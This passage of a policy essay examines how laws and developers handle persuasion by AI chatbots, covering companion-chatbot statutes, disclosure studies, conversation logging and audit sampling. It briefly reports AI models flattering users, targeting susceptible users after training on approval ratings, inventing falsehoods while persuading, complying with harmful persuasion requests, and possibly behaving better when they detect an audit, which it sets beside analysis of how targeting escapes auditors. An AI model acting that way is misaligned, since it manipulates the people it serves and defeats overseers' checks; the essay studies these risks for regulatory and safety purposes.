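A pension company's chatbot could meet all four conditions if it deliberately misstated the company's fees and a saver lost a large part of his pension by switching. A changed vote is a harder case, because the Act's preamble describes significant harm mainly in terms of physical health, mental health and money. The third condition is also difficult to prove for any one person. If a conversation changes the minds of 5 per cent of voters, a randomised experiment can show that share but not which voters changed their minds because of it. The Act's references to groups may help,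 since the evidence is about groups.

California's SB 243 instead depends on the kind of system. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general-purpose assistant does more than that, so it probably counts as a companion chatbot in California even if its developer never markets it as one. The operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

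Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law for children, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day unless a parent changes the settings. It also requires memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, except for older teenagers if the operator adds safeguards. Operators must take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, encouraging emotional reliance or claiming a special understanding of the child. They can't use personal information from a child's chats to target advertising, but they may show labelled, age-appropriate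 advertisements based on interest the child expresses in goods or services during the session.

The experiments on long-term use support some of these limits better than others. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day study, memory made people reveal more but didn't make them trust the chatbot faster. Turning memory off may protect a child's secrets more than it prevents attachment. The limits on flattery and emotional reliance come closer to addressing a warm manner, which Kirk and colleagues found to matter.

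SB 1119 may also leave a temporary gap in protections for minors. It removes SB 243's duties towards users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. If it takes effect on the 1 January after enactment, as most Californian laws do, those duties will end before their main replacements begin in July 2027.

New York's 2025 law requires operators of AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind every user, at least daily and during chats longer than three hours, that they aren't talking to a human, according to the New York State Senate. A second law, signed on 28 October 2026, bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The banned features include flattery and answers framed as the AI's personal opinions or emotional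 appeals, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild.

The first version of that bill, from January, went further and would have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" when talking to minors (New York State Senate, 2026). The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected during the bill's passage that vague definitions would discourage useful products for young people. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told LaCasse that even the final law doesn't make clear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behaviour begins. For example, an assistant that tells a 16-year-old her essay is good might be flattering her or giving accurate feedback.

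By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of chatbot safety law. They agree that users should be reminded that a companion is AI, but differ on how often. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that New York, Colorado and three other states require a reminder every three hours for all users, while Washington and Connecticut require one every hour for minors. Oregon's law begins in January 2027 and lets users sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law begins the same month and restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" towards minors. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives the example of a companion that asks for purchases to keep the relationship going.

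### China's combined approach

China's measures on human-like interactive services depend on both the relationship with the user and the size of the audience. They apply to AI that imitates a person's character and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. A provider must file a safety assessment before launching such a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The monthly threshold is about one in 14,000 people in China, while the DSA's is about one in ten people in the EU. A low threshold makes sense for emotional dependence, which can harm one person even if few others use the service.

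The measures also come closer than the American laws to banning harmful persuasion of adults. A provider may not use emotional manipulation to induce unreasonable decisions that damage a user's interests, foster dependence, or keep a user talking after they ask to leave. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Minors can't have virtual partners or virtual family members.

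Enforcement may be uneven, since fines under the measures reach only about $30,000, although officials can also order a provider to stop a service. The measures don't cover knowledge questions, customer service or work assistants unless they involve ongoing emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan (2026) describe the draft as a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on controlling content. The final measures still ban output that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values", and they protect users from manipulative companies much more than from the government.

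### One appeal in four formats

A hypothetical candidate for the US Senate wants to tell voters that her opponent voted to cut pensions and that they should therefore vote for her. Her campaign could run a television advertisement or pay a social media platform to show the message to people over 60. It could also have an AI text voters and discuss their worries about retirement. A companion app might make the same point when a lonely user mentions money. The table shows how US rules would treat each format, and how EU rules would treat the same appeal in a European election.

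| Format | What must someone disclose? | What must someone keep? | What must the sender avoid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisement | US: who paid, and the candidate's spoken approval. EU: sponsor, election and cost | US: the station's public file on the purchase. EU: records for seven years | Foreign funding: at any time in the US, and in the three months before an election in the EU |
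| Targeted advertisement | US: who paid. EU: the same details as on television, and the use of targeting | US: no general federal archive. EU: records for seven years, and a public archive on the largest platforms | EU: targeting without explicit consent or by profiles built from sensitive data |
| AI text conversation | US: no clear federal duty to name the sponsor or reveal the AI. EU: that it is AI, and probably the sponsor | US: no federal duty to keep transcripts for the public. EU: campaign records if it counts as political advertising | US: random or sequential dialling without consent. EU: harmful manipulation |
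| Remark by a companion app | US: the sponsor if a campaign paid for the remark; in New York, that the companion isn't human. EU: that it is AI, and any political sponsor | No general duty to keep political remarks for public inspection | New York, from 2027: personal opinions when talking to minors. EU: harmful manipulation |

The rules get weaker in the United States as the appeal becomes more private, although opponents then find it harder to correct.

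If the campaign pays for the companion app's remark, US election law can treat it much like a paid advertisement on a website. If the developer instructs the app to favour the candidate without being paid, or the app picks up that lean in training, the rule on paid placements doesn't apply. The user hears the same remark in all three cases and has the same reason to trust it.

New York's ban on personal opinions is the provision that most directly applies when an AI companion tells a user which candidate it prefers. From January 2027, saying this to a 17-year-old could break the law. Once the user turned 18 and could vote, the companion could share its preference freely.

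### Where mass one-to-one persuasion falls

The campaign's AI texts are the least regulated of the four formats in the United States. They reach far too few people for a rule like the DSA's to apply. Companion laws probably don't cover a chatbot that discusses one election for a few weeks and doesn't sustain a relationship with the voter. The federal list of public political communications includes telephone banks, mass mailings and paid internet placements but not text messages. Even if a court added text messages to the list, the conversations might not be similar enough to be counted together.

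Some states have their own rules, such as a 2018 California law that bars anyone from using an undisclosed bot online to deceive people in order to influence their vote. The law covers public-facing websites and apps, so it may not apply to private text messages.

EU law has fewer gaps. A chatbot must reveal that it is AI, and the definition of political advertising covers messages spread by any means. But the required labels and notices are designed for finished advertisements, while a chatbot writes a new message each time it replies. The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which would bring duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties to as late as December 2027.

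The law could close the American gap by counting all the AI conversations a sponsor runs for one election as a single communication. A campaign that held more than 500 of them in a month would then have to name its sponsor, as it does on a mass mailing. The conversations would count together because a single operator chose their aim, even though the model wrote every message differently. Counting by set of instructions would be easier to evade, since a campaign could write slightly different instructions for each small group of voters.

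### Does disclosure reduce persuasion?

Most of these laws rely on disclosure, usually telling people that they are talking to an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this remedy in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label.

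The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they wanted to share it, even though nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. The result held across parties, ages and levels of education. With a little over 500 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of a point or two, but not one large enough to cancel most of the messages' effect.

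These messages were fixed texts, but Chen and colleagues found the same in conversation, where their chatbot gained no detectable advantage by posing as a human teacher. Labeling an argument doesn't refute it, and readers who find it convincing may not care who wrote it.

Disclosure could still affect whether people start a conversation. Researchers paid the participants in both studies, so the studies couldn't measure how many voters would ignore a text once they knew a machine had sent it. If a label halved the number of conversations, the rough estimate of 500 votes changed per million people texted would fall to 250, even though each remaining conversation would be just as persuasive.

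Disclosing the sponsor may also be more useful than disclosing that the user is talking to an AI. If a pension company's chatbot displays "This company earns a fee if you switch," a saver has a specific reason to check its claims about fees. He wouldn't learn of the company's involvement from "You are talking to an AI." The Gallegos experiment isn't evidence against this kind of disclosure, because it tested labels about authorship, not conflicts of interest.

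Reminders are likely to help least in companion apps, where most users already know they are talking to software. Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached to models they knew were AI. A reminder every three hours may help someone who is starting to lose track of reality, but it does little to protect users from bad advice given by a system they like and trust.

### The case against keeping conversations

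A regulator could more thoroughly check a chatbot that persuades people in private by requiring its operator to keep records of the conversations. The regulator could then see whether a campaign had promised farmers higher food prices and shoppers lower ones, and whether the chatbot had made more false claims to some groups than to others.

Logging voters' conversations with a campaign's chatbot would seriously harm their privacy. A voter who discusses abortion may reveal her medical history, and EU data protection law treats both health and political opinions as sensitive. The logs could also identify wavering voters, who in a small town might then face pressure from an employer or a party official. Ballot secrecy doesn't cover what voters tell a chatbot before an election.

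Someone may later use the records for a purpose unrelated to why they were kept. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. In China, where the new measures require providers to retain network logs and ban subversive output, records of a private chat could expose a critic of the government. The measures also require encryption and let users delete their chat history.

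From July 2027, California will require chatbot operators to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if they learn that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of a chatbot, or if they have alerted a parent to an imminent risk. Those records would help a family or a prosecutor find out what happened, but they wouldn't help anyone investigate political persuasion.

Free-speech objections are strongest when a law burdens an individual or a publisher. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In 2019, a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish and keep details of the political advertisements on their websites. The law covered sites with as few as 100,000 monthly visitors and burdened the publishers rather than the campaigns that bought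 the advertisements. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), however, the Supreme Court upheld sponsor labels on political broadcasts, even as it freed companies to spend on elections. A law requiring campaigns to name themselves in AI conversations would therefore be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge than one requiring every chatbot company to record its users.

Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, in a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage that Character.AI's output was protected. But even if the output itself isn't protected, a political campaign that uses a chatbot has a right to speak, and voters have a right to listen.

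The law could ask campaigns to keep the chatbot's instructions and fact sheets instead of the voters' words. These documents are the nearest equivalent to the text of an advertisement, because they apply to every conversation and contain nothing that a voter said. They would show if a campaign had told the chatbot to say different things to farmers and shoppers, but they wouldn't show falsehoods that the model invented. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive models produced many such falsehoods without being told to lie.

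A small random sample of conversations could fill part of that gap. Suppose a chatbot makes a particular false claim in 1 per cent of its conversations. The chance that 300 randomly chosen conversations include at least one example is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

An auditor could therefore catch the problem in a campaign like Wisconsin's by reading 3 per cent of the conversations, with names removed, while the campaign deleted the rest. An outsider would have to choose the sample, or the campaign could keep only the conversations that made it look good. If the chatbot made the claim to only one voter in a thousand, the same sample would have about a 26 per cent chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 3,000 conversations, nearly a third of the total, so protecting a small group of targeted voters would require an auditor to read the private conversations of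 many other voters.

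## How design and testing should differ for personal and mass systems

Auditors who sample conversations learn what a chatbot has already told people. Developers can act earlier by testing a model before release and limiting what customers may do with it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all do some of this, but most of their published tests are better suited to assessing the risk from a hostile operator than from an assistant that advises one person for a year.

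### What three developers test

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists manipulation among the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if severe, large-scale harm could reasonably follow. Google calls this threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. The April 2026 edition was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

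For a model at the threshold, Google recommends security strong enough to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups from stealing it, because a thief could strip out its safeguards. Google also considers how widely it will release the model, and says a small private deployment may carry much less risk than a large public one. Judging risk by reach makes sense for elections, but less for a companion app with 5,000 lonely users, each of whom could come to serious harm. Google's framework has a lower tier for significant but not severe harm from weapons and from models that might escape human control, but no such tier for manipulation. The manipulation threshold also applies only to misuse, so it doesn't cover an assistant that has learned to flatter people without anyone intending it.

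Google tests this ability on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut et al.) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In some conversations they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards with a similarly one-sided selection of information. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour, but the results varied by topic and country. How often it used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how well it persuaded, so developers can't rank models' persuasiveness by counting manipulative sentences in transcripts. Each participant had one conversation with an unfamiliar system, which is closer to meeting a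 campaign's chatbot than to using a personal assistant over time.

A model's willingness to persuade needs a separate test. The research group FAR.AI reports in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that Gemini 3 Pro went along with almost every request, including some about mass murder. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade on plainly harmful topics.

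The newsletter frontierrisk objects in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) does include independent testing for manipulation, but Google still decides how to respond to the results.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from 2023, had made it one of four risks that OpenAI graded from low to critical. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that persuasion wasn't even on the new list of risks needing research. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for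 AI, told Fortune (2025) that the change looked like a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive. An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine that terms of service could handle the problem, and that persuasion is hard to test before release.

The researcher has a point, since much of the danger depends on who operates the system and how many people it reaches, which a company learns only after release. But Google's experiments show that testing before release is possible, though expensive. A company that stops grading persuasiveness may not notice when a new model is much better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still does not include persuasion among the tracked categories, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging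 Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after a model came close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

The replacement rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The February 2025 edition prohibited helping with "the targeted manipulation of political views", and Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this among the rules that customers couldn't override. As worded, the rule didn't cover untargeted persuasion. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) says it won't allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation, which covers both a message built for one voter and a campaign aimed at millions.

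A model can't enforce a rule about scale by itself. OpenAI acknowledges that when another company builds on its models, the model can't tell whether there is a separate user. A model arguing with one voter can't detect that the same operator is running 10,000 similar conversations, although the model provider's account records could show it. Models also break rules they could follow. *SpecEval* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79 per cent for following OpenAI's rules, and did worse on the rule against political manipulation.

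Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores for two models that were current in April.

| Test | What counts as success | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts about elections | Refusing 300 harmful requests and helping with 300 legitimate ones | 100% | 99.8% |
| Simulated influence operations over several turns | An appropriate response to a bad actor's tactics | 94% | 90% |
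| Prompts from across the political spectrum | Equal depth and care for opposing views | 95% | 96% |
| More than 600 prompts about the US midterms | Searching the web for current information | 92% | 95% |

A perfect score on 300 harmful requests doesn't rule out occasional failures. A model that wrongly helped with 1 per cent of such requests would have about a 5 per cent chance of scoring perfectly. The scores on influence operations are more worrying, because an operator can try again. If Opus 4.7 fails 6 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, an operator who tries 12 times has a better than even chance of getting help. However, repeated attempts leave a pattern in the account's history, and Anthropic monitors that history with automated classifiers and a team of investigators.

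Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on. When the safeguards were off, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need a lot of human direction. None of these tests measures whether someone who talks to Claude every day for a month ends up with different opinions.

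### Controls for a system that serves one person

Limits on memory would mainly protect a user's privacy, since memory made people in the five-day experiment reveal more but didn't make them trust the chatbot faster. Wiping everything, though, would stop the saver's assistant from reminding him that he cares about low fees. A narrower rule would let an assistant use a fact only for the purpose the user had in mind. If he mentions his divorce while asking about a tenancy, the assistant shouldn't use it to recommend a pension. A developer could test this by planting such facts in memory and checking whether later recommendations change. OpenAI says that personalisation in ChatGPT must not override the Model Spec's firmer rules, but it only encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same principle.

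A developer can also stop rewarding a model for the time users spend with it. A good answer about a tax form may end the conversation, so a long session is weak evidence that the assistant helped. Training on approval ratings taught one model to target susceptible simulated users, but these ratings are harder to give up because they also reveal wrong answers. A developer could use instant ratings only to find faults and train on ratings collected weeks later, when users know how the advice turned out. It would get fewer ratings, and might lose revenue if people used the product less. It is unclear how much delayed ratings would help, because a user may never discover that the advice was bad.

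A developer can keep advertising out of advice by giving the model that writes the answer no information about who has paid, and showing labelled advertisements beside the answer. An auditor could test this by asking the same thousand questions with a sponsor's campaign switched on and off. If the recommendations changed, the separation would have failed. Advertisers would probably pay less for this arrangement, which might mean a worse free service for people who can't afford a subscription.

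A duty of loyalty is harder to turn into a design, whatever the law requires. In the Model Spec, an operator's instructions outrank the user's. That suits a shop whose chatbot should discuss only the shop's products, but a loyal assistant would need a rule that it never secretly works against its user, even if an operator tells it to. A pension company could still run a sales chatbot, as long as it didn't present the chatbot as the saver's own adviser. The developer would lose some business from operators who want more control. The model would also have to judge what is in the saver's interest, and might refuse to help him buy a risky fund that he fully understands.

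### Controls for thousands of private conversations

A developer that wants to restrict mass one-to-one persuasion has to know who is running it. It could check an operator's identity before allowing large numbers of political conversations, and require vendors such as Convos to name the campaign they are working for. Google already lists user verification among its possible safeguards. The checks would burden small groups and endanger dissidents who can't safely register. They would also miss operators who run freely available models on their own computers.

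A cap on simultaneous conversations can be a weak limit on a campaign's reach. If the Wisconsin campaign's roughly 10,000 conversations took 14 minutes each, as in the contest with debaters, and were spread evenly over 20 twelve-hour days, the chatbot held only about ten at once. A cap of 100 would have allowed about ten times as many conversations as the campaign had. In practice, conversations bunch together after each batch of texts, so a low cap would slow a campaign, but a limit on the total number of voters would restrict its reach more directly. Either limit could also force a nonpartisan helpline to turn people away the night before an election. Unless operators are verified, a campaign could get around both limits by opening more accounts.

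The best evidence is for limits on message length and speed, since AI that wrote short replies at human speed lost its lead over coached debaters. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether one limit would be enough. These limits would reduce the effect of each conversation but not the number of conversations, because a chatbot can talk to other voters while it waits. Both limits would annoy someone who wants a full explanation of a ballot measure, which is a reason to apply them to campaign chatbots but not to personal assistants.

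A developer could also require the model to be accurate regardless of the operator's instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report that, in the latest version of their conspiracy experiments, telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. An accuracy requirement would barely restrict honest operators. It probably works less well in ordinary politics, where a persuader can choose which true facts to present. Lin and colleagues' chatbots persuaded voters even though the chatbots were instructed to stick to the facts.

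### Warnings in public forums

Readers of a public forum need to know whether the people agreeing with one another are independent. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm, let users hide them or move them down the feed, and briefly explain where they came from. The shields could score posts on the user's device, so nobody else would learn what she reads.

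False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 1,000 of a forum's 100,000 accounts belong to a swarm, and the shield catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of real people. It would flag 900 fake accounts and 1,980 genuine ones. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer real people but miss more of the swarm. Schroeder and colleagues also warn that swarms could corrupt the shared reports such a system relies on by approving their own propaganda and reporting their opponents. They don't test the shields. The closest support for shields is Connor Desai's finding that explaining the sources helps, but a shield could explain them only if it had identified them correctly.

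The paper also suggests making fake accounts more expensive, through small subscription fees or checks that verify people but let them post anonymously. But millions of people online have no identity documents, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Platforms may resist these measures because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertising money. The paper therefore suggests that app stores and advertising markets could exclude platforms that don't comply.

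### What an audit can and cannot find

For private conversations, an outside auditor has to do the job that other readers do in a forum. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant favours one of two candidates. Reviewers read a random sample of answers, with names removed, and mark which candidate each answer favours. If an even-handed assistant would favour each candidate half the time, how many conversations would reveal that the true figure is 52 per cent? For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the lean at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the sample size is

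((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4996) / 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

The same number of conversations is enough whether the assistant has a million users or a hundred million. When everyone gets the same slight lean, each conversation adds a little evidence of it. The calculation assumes that 50 per cent is the right benchmark, which the better candidate's supporters may dispute. Comparing the assistant with a rival product instead would take about 9,800 conversations from each.

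Now suppose that the assistant treats nearly everyone fairly but manipulates one user in 10,000. Among ten million users, that is 1,000 people. If the auditor reads one conversation per user, the chance that the sample includes even one of them is

1 − 0.9999⁴⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

If a system targets one conversation in every 10,000, the other 9,999 contain no evidence of the targeting, however carefully an auditor reads them. The average would barely change either. If every targeted user heard only answers that favoured one candidate, the overall share of favourable answers would rise from 50 to 50.005 per cent.

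| What the auditor is looking for | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| A lean from 50% to 52% in everyone's answers | About 4,900 |
| At least one conversation with a targeted user, with 95% certainty | About 30,000 |
| The same targeting, from the average answer alone | About 785 million |
| At least one targeted user, if all of them are among the 1% of users who seem most vulnerable and the auditor samples only that group | About 300 |

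A reviewer who reads thousands of answers may come across one aimed at a targeted user and mistake it for ordinary advice, because nothing in the conversation shows what the assistant would have told somebody else. A better test for a personal system uses pairs of invented users who ask identical questions but differ in one respect, such as whether they mention having nobody else to talk to. If the assistant tells one to see a doctor and the other to keep chatting, the auditor has found the targeting without searching millions of private conversations.

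An auditor who tests a system with matched pairs of invented users has to guess which trait to vary, and a model that detects the test may behave better than it would with real users. Sampling real conversations from vulnerable users would avoid both problems, but strangers would have to read the most sensitive chats on the service. The auditor could start with invented users and ask for real conversations only where a matched pair got different advice.
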